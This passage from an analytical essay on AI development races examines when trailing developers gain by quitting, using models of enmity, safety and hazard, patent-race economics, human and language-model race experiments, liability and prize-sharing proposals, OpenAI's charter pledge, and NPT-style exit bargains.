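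Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by November SpaceX was making more than half of its money by renting computing power to those two companies. Musk had also pushed aside some of the company's own AI projects, including the image generator Grok Imagine. But SpaceX kept its newer data centres for its own AI work, and its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in June that it had not given up on Grok. So xAI became a supplier to its rivals while still competing with them.

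The effect on safety is hard to judge. The transfer moved chips from xAI, which has an F in the Future of Life Institute's safety grades, to Anthropic, which has the highest grade, a C+. If the grades reflect how the companies work, each chip may now create less danger than it would have at xAI. But Anthropic is also closer to building the most dangerous systems, and more computing power could bring them sooner. The transfer may also be temporary, since Musk has said that SpaceX can end the agreement with enough notice and might need the capacity back if computing power became extremely scarce.

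## Whether a trailing developer gains by quitting

A trailing developer that quits can make the world safer and still be worse off, because it gives up its chance of winning while most of the benefit of the lower risk goes to other people. Whether it gains by quitting depends partly on its enmity toward its rivals, E. It values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 - E, and a disaster at 0.

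### The private choice under winner-only risk

Suppose a laggard, k, faces one rival, the leader L. If the laggard stays in the race, it wins with probability p. The winner avoids disaster with probability s_k if it is the laggard and s_L if it is the leader. Assume for now that research costs nothing and that the leader doesn't react if the laggard quits.

If the laggard quits, the leader wins and the laggard can expect s_L(1 - E). If it stays, it can expect

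p s_k + (1 - p)s_L(1 - E)

Staying is better if s_k is greater than s_L(1 - E), or in terms of enmity, if

E > 1 - s_k/s_L

If the laggard's safety is 0.5 and the leader's is 0.9, the laggard stays in the race when its enmity is above 0.44. A laggard at least as safe as the leader gains nothing by quitting, even if it hardly minds losing.

The condition doesn't depend on p, the laggard's chance of winning. Quitting changes the outcome only when the laggard would have won, so the laggard needs to compare only those cases. In each of them, quitting replaces a laggard victory that has a 50 percent chance of being safe with a leader victory that has a 90 percent chance of being safe. A smaller p makes these cases rarer but doesn't change which option is better, so a laggard with a 1 percent chance of winning makes the same choice as one with a 40 percent chance.

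If all developers have the same enmity, a change of winner only moves the prize from one to another, so their combined payoff depends only on whether they avoid disaster. They are therefore jointly better off if the less safe developer quits. But if the laggard has a safety of 0.5 and the leader 0.9, the laggard does better by staying whenever its enmity is above 0.44. At an enmity of 0.6 and a 10 percent chance of winning, its expected payoff is 0.374 if it stays and 0.360 if it quits, although staying raises the risk of disaster by 4 percentage points.

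The laggard has so little at stake that the leader's response could easily decide whether it gains by quitting. If the exit allowed the leader to raise its safety from 0.9 to 0.94, quitting would be worth 0.376 and the laggard would prefer it. But the exit would change the leader's behaviour only if the laggard were a serious enough threat.

### The private choice under every-contestant risk

A laggard that endangers the world while it races has more reason to quit. Let h be the cumulative hazard it would add by staying, and H the total for its rivals. If it quits, the world survives with probability exp(-H), and the laggard gets 1 - E. If it stays, the world survives with probability exp(-H - h), and in that case the laggard has a chance p of winning. Its expected payoff from staying is

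exp(-H - h)(1 - E + pE)

and it stays if

E/(1 - E) > (exp(h) - 1)/p

The table gives the enmity above which the laggard stays.

| Laggard's chance of winning | Hazard of 0.01 | Hazard of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 2% | 0.33 | 0.84 |

A trailing developer adds to the danger whether it wins or loses, so whether it gains by quitting depends partly on its chance of winning. A developer with a 2 percent chance takes on the same extra danger as one with a 30 percent chance but can expect much less in return. The danger its rivals create does not affect the choice, because it reduces the value of staying and the value of quitting by the same proportion.

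Every laggard above the threshold harms other people by staying, unless its exit would prolong the race or make its rivals less careful. In the earlier example, with hazards of 0.09 for the rivals and 0.10 for the laggard, staying raises the chance of disaster by 8.7 percentage points. With a 10 percent chance of winning and an enmity of 0.8, the laggard gains only 0.049 by staying.

### Running costs

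Staying in a race also costs money. Let c be the laggard's remaining cost, measured on the same scale as its payoffs. Money already spent doesn't count, because quitting won't bring it back. Under winner-only risk, the laggard now stays only if

E > 1 - s_k/s_L + c/(p s_L)

With safeties of 0.5 and 0.9, a 10 percent chance of winning and a cost of 0.02, the enmity threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.67. The chance of winning now matters a great deal. If it were 3 percent, a laggard would quit at any level of enmity, because staying would gain it at most 0.015, less than the cost.

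If the laggard is careless, these costs bring its choice closer to the common interest. But they can also drive out a developer whose presence makes disaster less likely, because the laggard bears the whole cost of staying while everyone shares the added safety. Suppose the laggard's safety is 0.95, the leader's is 0.8, the laggard's chance of winning is 5 percent and its enmity is 0.2. Before costs, staying is worth 0.0155 to the laggard. If staying costs 0.02, it quits, and the risk of disaster rises by 0.75 percentage points.

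Under every-contestant risk, running costs make the rivals' hazard relevant again. In the example with an enmity of 0.8, staying was worth 0.049 before costs. If the rivals' hazard were 1.39, the total in Gan's main scenario, staying would be worth only 0.013. With a cost of 0.02, the laggard would therefore stay in the safer race but leave the more dangerous one, because probably nobody would survive to benefit from the prize.

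### Why a small lead can end a race

Economists have found that running costs can make a firm give up when it is barely behind. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) study two firms with the same research technology, one of which starts slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. Either firm would expect a profit if it were the only one doing the research, but both would expect a loss if neither ever quit.

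The late starter drops out immediately, however small its rival's head start. The early starter will be the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile even against a rival that never leaves. Once it gets there, it will stay, and the late starter will have to quit to avoid further losses. Both firms can foresee this, so the late starter saves its money by leaving at the beginning, even if its chance of making the discovery was almost as good as the leader's.

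The argument assumes that both firms would lose money if they raced to the end. If each could make a profit, neither would have a reason to quit. It also assumes that firms can't commit in advance to staying in the race. If they could, the follower might commit to racing whatever happened, and the leader might quit instead.

A follower also has a reason to stay if it might take the lead. In one version of the model, the firms must make a preliminary invention before starting on the patentable one. A follower that gets lucky with the preliminary invention leapfrogs the leader, which may then quit. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that the follower needs a chance of becoming the favourite to stay in the race, even if it has a good chance of winning.

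Secrecy can have the same effect. In another version, the firms move one or two steps per period towards a finishing line, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Each firm sees only what its rival had done by the end of the previous period. A follower two or more steps behind quits. A follower one step behind might catch up before the leader notices, so it sometimes quits and sometimes takes two steps.

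Suppose that the patent is worth 100, and that taking one step in a period costs 4 and taking two costs 12. If the leader is three steps from the finish and the follower is four, the formulas give the follower a 91 percent chance of quitting and a 9 percent chance of sprinting. The leader still sprints about 68 percent of the time. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress shrinks towards zero, even a follower one step behind always quits.

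Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, show that who wins depends on each player's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and otherwise competition affects it only in the first stage. A trailing developer that is going to lose such a race therefore puts little pressure on the leader, and its departure would change little.

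In *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985), one player mainly wants to stop the other from winning, and this gives it a strategic advantage. That motive roughly corresponds to high enmity, which suggests that a hostile trailing developer would be harder to discourage than one that simply wanted the prize.

Under uncertainty, trailing competitors tend to slow down rather than quit. In the main model of Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. Vickers also describes a contest like a tug-of-war, in which a player wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. Once one player leads, both sharply reduce their effort, but neither stops until the contest is over. Kassab and Xie (2025) found a similar pattern in laboratory patent races between randomly paired participants, with average effort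 highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers.

None of these models includes a disaster, so in them a follower quits to save money. They fit a risky technology race best if staying is expensive, progress is visible and the follower has little hope of taking the lead. An AI company whose existing products pay for its research may not expect a loss, in which case the argument for quitting immediately doesn't apply.

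### Why some laggards gamble

A follower in a risky technology race can catch up by spending more or being lucky, as in a patent race, but it can also deploy its technology before the technology is ready. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models this choice for two states. There are three levels of knowledge about the technology, and each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can deploy the technology at any time or wait until it knows more. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge, a state can deploy without danger.

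A simplified calculation shows why laggards differ. Suppose that a laggard will certainly lose if it waits, and that deploying now gives it a chance w of winning and a chance d of causing a disaster. If neither happens, it loses anyway. Deploying is worthwhile if

E > d/(w + d)

If w is 20 percent and d is 10 percent, the trailing developer gambles if enmity is above 0.33. If it is further behind, so that w is only 2 percent and d is still 10 percent, it gambles only if enmity is above 0.83.

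In the full model, a laggard might also catch up by waiting, which makes waiting more attractive. As before, weak or moderately hostile laggards hold back, while a capable and highly hostile one cuts corners. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

A capable and hostile laggard can become safer by catching up. With more knowledge, it can get the same performance from a version of the technology it understands better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe therefore suggest that outsiders could sometimes reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops competing. They warn against applying this too generally and think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never makes a race safer.

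A laggard's restraint can also disappear when the technology becomes safer. In one example, the enmity is 0.3 and the laggard holds back if its most capable version has about an 18 percent chance of causing a disaster. If safety research lowers that chance to 16 percent, both states deploy their most capable versions at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. Further safety improvements then reduce it.

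A laggard that holds back in this model has not quit, because it keeps learning at no cost and will deploy later if it gets the chance. The paper leaves races in which a laggard gives up to future work. It predicts that effort and corner-cutting would peak around the point where the laggard was about to give up, because a little more of either would then be worth most. If so, a laggard might be most dangerous shortly before it quits.

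The results are similar with three or more states. But at intermediate levels of enmity and laggard capability, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader. So a gap behind the leaders can make the race safer even when the laggard doesn't quit.

### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave when they are behind. The researchers, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, paired participants online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, both chose between a safe step and a longer, unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

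Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. A participant who chose Unsafe against a safe opponent earned 2.4 points, while the opponent earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each, and if both chose Safe, they earned 1 each. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

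The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. The results supported neither of the main preregistered predictions. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum setback risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their attitude to risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

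The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis and is weaker than the title suggests. The table shows how being one more step behind changed the odds of choosing Unsafe, meaning the chance of an unsafe choice divided by the chance of a safe one. The figures come from adding the coefficients in the most detailed statistical model.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step behind |
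|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +34% |
| Only the opponent chose Unsafe | +8% |
| Only the participant chose Unsafe | -16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | -19% |

The increase after two safe choices was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this effect would raise the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to 57 percent. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position for all histories, participants who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but this difference wasn't significant either.

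The opponent's behaviour mattered more. Participants who had just chosen Safe had 83 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Even this doesn't prove that the opponent's choice caused the switch, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

A setback hurt only the participant who suffered it, unlike a shared disaster, and only participants who won or tied could suffer one. A participant who had given up on winning would therefore still do best to choose Unsafe, because it paid more. Participants who chose Unsafe while behind could have been trying to catch up, or they could have given up.

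Participants also had no option to quit. They could choose only Safe or Unsafe, and anyone who let the two-minute limit run out was removed from the experiment, which also ended the race for their opponent. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about how laggards behave when they have to continue, but not about how many would have left if they could have kept their earnings.

### The same race with language models

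*Humans Are More Diverse* had AI language models play the same game and added races with three to five players. In two-player races, the models' average rate of unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The human average was 56 percent.

The table gives the percentage of choices that were unsafe for two small OpenAI models in different positions in the larger races. Some of the instructions gave the model a persona that was cautious or willing to take risks.

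| Model and persona | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, none | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-taking | 63 | 54 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, none | 84 | 85 | 87 |

Without a persona, GPT-5-nano took more risk when it was behind. With a risk-taking persona it took more risk when it was ahead, perhaps because unsafe steps are longer and taking many of them tends to put a player in front. This could also explain why human winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. GPT-5.4-nano took almost the same risk in every position.

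The models also probably did not always interpret the race correctly. When the researchers tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time. The persona in the instructions affected behaviour much more than position in the race did, with a difference of 50 to 98 percentage points between the most cautious and most daring personas. These results are therefore a poor guide to how a trailing company would behave. The models also had no option to quit.

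### Whether a shared catastrophe cancels out

If a disaster would ruin everyone, a large enough disaster might seem to frighten every developer out of the race. Tan argued in December 2025 that it would not. In his model, two players can each deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize, V. The technology is safe with probability s. If it isn't, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Deploying costs I. The player that deploys first can expect

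sV - (1 - s)D - I

and the other can expect

-(1 - s)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever sV exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, the technology has a 50 percent chance of being safe and a catastrophe costs each player 200. The player who deploys first can expect -60 and the other -100. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy first than let the other do so. If the catastrophe cost 2,000, the payoffs would be -960 and -1,000, and going first would still be better by 40. Tan calls the range of prizes where players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With a catastrophe cost of 200, it runs from 20 to 220, and a more costly catastrophe would raise the upper limit.

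Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive as long as its enemy doesn't strike either. The more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason to wait. In the technology race he describes, waiting doesn't protect a developer, because its rival is about to deploy something just as dangerous.

That is a strong assumption. The rival might instead take another year and spend it on safety research. In Tan's formula for safety, the chance of failure falls by the same proportion each year, so if two years of research had brought safety to 0.5, a third would bring it to about 0.65. A player would then hold back if the loss from a catastrophe exceeded about 273, ignoring the effect of the delay on the value of the prize. Tan accepts that a leader able to verify that its rival was far behind would again take the possible catastrophe into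 account. He also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose whether to race at all, and cooperation can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the advantage of going first. Tan's result applies once a race is under way and the rival's acceleration is taken as given.

The cancellation also requires both players to be equally safe, which matters especially for a laggard. In the earlier example, the laggard has a safety of 0.5 and the leader 0.9. Leaving aside the cost of deploying, winning gives the laggard a 50 percent chance of a prize worth 100 but raises the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 50 percent. The laggard therefore prefers to let the leader win if it would lose more than 125 in a catastrophe.

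This is the earlier exit condition in different units. With a prize of 100 and a catastrophe valued at -125, losing safely is 125 points better than catastrophe and winning safely is 225 points better, so enmity is 100/225, or 0.44. A worse catastrophe lowers enmity because losing the race is less bad by comparison. If the laggard is just as safe as the leader, the threshold is zero and any enmity keeps it in the race, which is Tan's result.

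If a developer is safer than its rival, the risk of catastrophe gives it a reason to race. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and concludes that the developers most worried about disaster may race the hardest. The premium depends on how safe a developer believes it is, so a careless trailing developer that thinks it is careful will stay in a race it would have quit if it had judged its own system accurately.

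Under every-contestant risk, a laggard's decision whether to quit doesn't depend on the danger its rivals create, as in the exit condition without running costs, but it does depend on the danger the laggard itself creates. So "everyone else is racing anyway" is a good reason for a laggard to disregard the danger from others, but not the danger it creates.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to make the catastrophe count in the decision again. One is to make the developer that deploys an unsafe system pay a penalty that its rival doesn't. He calculates that a penalty of 2D would make a developer wait as long as a planner who counted both developers' losses. Since nobody could collect the penalty after the worst disasters, the developer would have to deposit the money in advance and would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate.

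Tan admits that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller penalty would still help. His formula also overstates the penalty needed, because it counts the penalty only when the system fails. Under his proposal, a developer that deploys without a certificate loses the money whether or not the system fails, so a certain loss of 2(1 - s)D would have the same effect. In the example with an even chance of failure and a catastrophe cost of 200, the penalty would be 200 instead of 400.

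The penalty needed to make a careless laggard quit can be much smaller. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe means a loss of 50, and safety is again 0.5 for the laggard and 0.9 for the leader. The laggard then expects to do 30 points better by winning than by conceding. If it had to pay a penalty only when its system failed, which would happen half the time, any penalty above 60 would remove its reason to stay. Double liability would set the penalty at 100, which is more than enough. The leader would expect to pay much less under the same rule because its system fails only a tenth of the time.

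Tan's other proposal is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, so that coming second is less of a defeat. For two equally safe players, the share has to be

(1 - s)D/(I + 2(1 - s)D)

for them to wait as long as the planner would. In the example with a prize of 100 and a catastrophe cost of 200, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent. The share approaches half as the catastrophe becomes more costly.

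Again, a careless laggard would quit for a smaller share of the prize than a careful one would. With a catastrophe cost of 50 and safeties of 0.5 and 0.9, it would prefer to quit if the loser's share was more than about 21 percent. This assumes that a developer still receives its share after quitting. If only developers still in the race could claim a share, sharing the prize would give a laggard with no hope of winning a reason to stay.

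## Pledges, payments and bargains to secure an exit

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It made this promise before anyone could know whether it would lead or trail in the race. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

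By March 2026 critics were arguing that the race had reached this trigger. They are right only if another project is ahead, will probably finish within two years and is careful enough to deserve help. OpenAI named nobody in the charter to judge these questions, so in practice it judges them itself. In the earlier example with monthly success rates of 4, 3 and 1 percent, if each developer were working alone, A would have a 62 percent chance of succeeding within two years and B would have a 51 percent chance. Both pass the suggested test of a better-than-even chance, so the test can't determine which of them should stand aside for the other.

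Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the promise out of the five principles he published in April 2026. He comes closest to it in *Our principles* (2026), where he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-authors argue that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, a view that would be unusual for a company preparing to leave the race.

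But OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June, with the promise intact. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set the conditions for OpenAI's reorganisation into a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit. It commits the new company to publish the charter, which it describes as containing the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

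It is debatable whether this obliges OpenAI to keep the promise. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the reorganisation, reads the clause as requiring the company to adopt the charter's principles, and 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast page, lists the promise as still binding. On a narrower reading, OpenAI only has to publish a document. The non-profit must warn the attorney general before agreeing to change the company's mission, but the agreement contains no such rule for the charter. In September the coalition asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to explain how it would carry it out.

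### What the promise is good for

OpenAI said it made its promise because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues model this problem. In the example with capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2, the runner-up's exit cut the risk from 70 to 20 percent. If the runner-up also assisted the leader and raised its capability by 0.1, the risk would fall to 10 percent. The same promise from the third team would reduce the risk only if that team also assisted the leader.

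The requirement that the other project be safety-conscious also suits winner-only risk, but under every-contestant risk it would often delay a useful exit. A laggard's own experiments are then dangerous no matter who leads, so it keeps adding to the risk while it waits for a safety-conscious leader to assist.

Even a sincere promise of this kind is hard to enforce. It would mainly benefit the public and a competitor, and neither is a party to the California agreement. Before the reorganisation, OpenAI's operating agreement put the charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The new company's directors must still consider only the mission on safety and security questions, but as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions those are.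 Leaving the race could count as either a safety or a business decision. The non-profit could replace directors who refused to leave the race, but nine of its own 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page.

### Who would pay for an exit

If a laggard gains by staying, its rivals could pay it to leave. In one example, A, B and C have 60, 30 and 10 percent chances of winning. C adds a cumulative hazard of 0.10, and A and B together add 0.09. At an enmity of 0.8, staying is worth 0.049 to C, so C will accept any payment worth more than that to leave.

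C's exit is worth 0.108 to A and 0.063 to B, partly because it makes a disaster less likely and partly because they inherit C's chance of winning. Either rival could pay C's whole price and still come out ahead, but each would prefer the other to pay.

| Who pays C | A's gain after paying | B's gain after paying |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.059 | 0.063 |
| B alone | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| A and B equally | 0.084 | 0.038 |
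| Nobody, so C stays | 0 | 0 |

If each waits for the other to pay, C stays and both lose. Two payers might well reach a deal, but agreement gets harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose nine equal rivals shared the hazard of 0.09 and each had a 10 percent chance of winning, the same as C. Each would gain only 0.032 from C's exit, so none would pay 0.049 alone, although together they would gain 0.29. People outside the race also benefit from the 8.7-point fall in the risk of disaster, but nobody negotiates for them unless a government does.

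Under winner-only risk, it is easier to tell who should pay for an exit. Suppose that A, B and C's systems would fail in 10, 20 and 50 percent of cases, enmity is again 0.8, and all of C's chance of winning would pass to A. C's exit is then worth 0.080 to A and only 0.008 to B, while C would want at least 0.032 to leave. A therefore has no reason to wait for B to contribute. If C's chance passed to B instead, B would gain 0.070 and A 0.006. When everyone's capability is known, the leader has the most to gain from the runner-up's exit.

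A careful laggard's exit would make the world more dangerous, but in this example an heir would not pay for it. If C's system would fail only 5 percent of the time, C would want 0.077 to leave, and its exit would be worth only 0.071 to A. The margin is small, though. If having one fewer competitor also let A raise its prices, and that was worth another 0.01, A would pay and the risk would rise from 12.5 to 13 percent.

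### Payments for not selling

A trailing developer may be able to charge more for dropping out than its own chance of winning is worth. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) study a seller whose customers are harmed if somebody else gets the goods. How much a customer will pay depends on what the seller would do if that customer refused. Jehiel and his co-authors find that the seller can collect money even from customers who receive nothing, and that when the harm is large enough, the seller earns most by taking payments and selling to nobody.

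Suppose there is one weapon and two possible buyers. Owning it is worth 10 to either, and each would lose 30 if the other had it. The seller can charge one of them 40, which is 10 for the weapon and 30 to keep it from the other. Or it can offer to keep the weapon and charge each of them 30, for a total of 60, by threatening to deliver it to the rival of anyone who refuses. If the harm were only 5, the seller would earn more by selling the weapon (15) than by keeping it (10).

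A trailing developer with no hope of winning can still be paid to leave the race if a rival would otherwise buy its staff and chips, which are a little like the weapon in this respect. In the race with capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2, the third team's engineers could raise the runner-up to 0.75 and so cut the leader's chance of a safe victory from 30 to 25 percent. If a safe victory is worth 1 to the leader, it would pay up to 0.05 for the third team to shut down without selling to the runner-up.

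In an earlier version with the same title, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1994) add that the seller's best scheme still works when buyers act together, as long as the buyers can't pay one another. Technology companies can pay one another where the law allows it, so a laggard might find its rivals harder to play off against each other than the two buyers in the example.

### Giving up one technology in return for others

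A leader can compensate a laggard for dropping out with technology instead of money. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose that the laggard give up the most dangerous technology and that the leader share others in return. Their model has two states, one of them ahead. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause a failure that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery is transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. The state that reaches it first benefits in every later period, and the other is harmed.

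Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the laggard stays the same distance behind. The leader keeps the final, transformative discovery for itself, so it is certain to win. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without having to develop it.

Both states also suffer fewer failures if the laggard drops out. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state doing research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each advance at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative. A leader working alone therefore needs 25 periods on average to make a transformative advance. If the laggard raced too but never caught up, the race would last just as long but two states would be causing failures, so the expected number of failures would double. This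 is every-contestant risk, except that a failure does harm without ending the game.

No court enforces the bargain, so it relies on what game theorists call a grim trigger. If the leader fails to share after a discovery, or the laggard does any research, both return to racing permanently. Each state keeps its side only while it prefers the bargain to racing, which depends on the gap between leader and laggard. In the same example, where a state's harm per period from losing is four times its benefit per period from winning, the bargain holds at only one size of gap.

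| Pieces of knowledge between them | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Would stop research | Would share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Would stop research | Prefers not to share | Race |

A laggard only one step behind has too good a chance of winning to drop out. When the gap is three steps, the leader is confident enough of winning that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

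It doesn't always apply. If everyday AI advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If failures are harmful enough, the leader keeps sharing however far ahead it is, just to stop the laggard's experiments. And if everyday advances are very valuable, the bargain fails whatever the gap. Surprisingly, a higher cost of losing can help the bargain. When Stafford and Trager cut that cost from 4 to 1, the bargain failed at every gap because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share.

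Stafford and Trager also considered a bargain in which the leader pays the laggard money instead of sharing technology. A single payment up front fails unless a government can enforce the contract, since the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can fail because the laggard falls further behind while it is being paid, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard would therefore start racing again just before the payments stopped. The leader would expect that and stop paying sooner still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the deal collapses. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the gap constant. Cash does work in some cases, including some where sharing technology doesn't, and it is more likely to work if discoveries are rare, because the final payment is then a long way off.

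The bargain lasts because the laggard can come back, so strictly speaking it has paused rather than exited. If it destroyed its ability to compete, the leader would have no reason to keep sharing. A laggard asked to leave for good should therefore want full payment upfront, and the leader should want a court that can hold the laggard to the deal. Two companies in one country may have such a court, but two rival states don't.

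### The non-proliferation treaty

The model for this bargain is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without. From the second half of 1967 the two superpowers revised the draft, and the version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members without nuclear weapons are not building them.

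Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in nuclear non-proliferation. Some countries were close enough to a bomb that the superpowers had to offer them something, but most were far enough away that they valued help with civilian nuclear technology more than a weapons programme. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

The treaty wasn't the only reason for restraint, since American and Soviet allies also had security guarantees. The historian Swango denies that it was a trade, pointing out that the United States also helped some countries that hadn't joined. The help may also have been risky. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The same worry would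 apply to AI, where it may be harder to share a useful system without bringing the recipient closer to a dangerous one.

The timing also differs. The superpowers already had the bomb when they asked others to drop out of the race, so those others could no longer come first. A trailing AI developer would be giving up a chance to come first, so it might reasonably ask for more.

### Giving away the winner's gains

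Another way to make leaving more attractive is to make winning less so. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance that whoever wins will donate a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Let t be the share the winner gives away, and let d measure how bad a developer considers the donations compared with keeping the money, from 0 (just as good as its own victory) to 1 (no better than a disaster). The developers then behave as if their enmity were

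E(1 - t)/(1 - td)

If the winner donates half and d is 0.2, enmity falls to 56 percent of its original level. In the race with a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.54, and the risk falls from 70 to 46 percent. A pledge of about 75 percent would make the leader completely safe. If d were 1, the pledge would change nothing, because a developer would hate losing the money to charity as much as losing everything.

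The clause also lowers the value of staying in. Under winner-only risk, the laggard with a safety of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.6 stayed in against a leader with a safety of 0.9. The half-share pledge lowers its effective enmity to 0.33, below its threshold of 0.44, so it quits. Under every-contestant risk, the laggard that wanted a payment of 0.049 to leave would now leave without one, because its effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.44 and its threshold is 0.51. A laggard that is safer than the leader would still stay unless its running costs were too high, so the clause mainly pushes out careless laggards. Because the money goes to good causes, a developer can benefit from it after leaving the race. If the losers shared the prize instead, a developer might have to stay in to benefit.

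The developers would have to agree to the clause. Bova, Müller and Harack, who built the model, suggest that it take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that nobody gives up profits while a rival keeps its own. Each developer then compares everyone signing with no one signing. With three teams, a capability range of 1, an enmity of 1 and everyone's capability about to become public, each developer can expect a payoff of only 0.083 from an ordinary race, because the risk is 75 percent and its chance of winning is one in three. If all three pledged the whole prize, they would have no reason to cut safety because there would be nothing left to race for. Each would prefer that even if it valued the donations at only a tenth as much as winning.

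Developers have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, and in the model they seldom want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. The exception is a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe, since it would give away money and get nothing back. Enforcement is another weakness, because the winner has to pay after it has won, when its technology might be powerful enough to let it obstruct the courts meant to make it pay.

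### Checking that a developer has really left

A developer that is paid to leave can go on working in secret. Stafford and Trager tested their bargain assuming that the leader can't observe the laggard's research at all. The laggard can then accept shared technology while still trying to overtake the leader, though it can't openly use its own discoveries, and an accident would expose it. In some cases the laggard would be too tempted to cheat, so the leader refuses to share anything. But if transformative AI is likely to be far off, or accidents are frequent or very harmful, the laggard has more to lose than gain by cheating, and the bargain holds without inspections.

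They also considered the reverse case, in which the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries. The leader then has to share something on a fixed schedule. If the leader has a run of bad luck and the laggard catches up, the leader will have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating. The deal can therefore break down even though both sides have kept to it.

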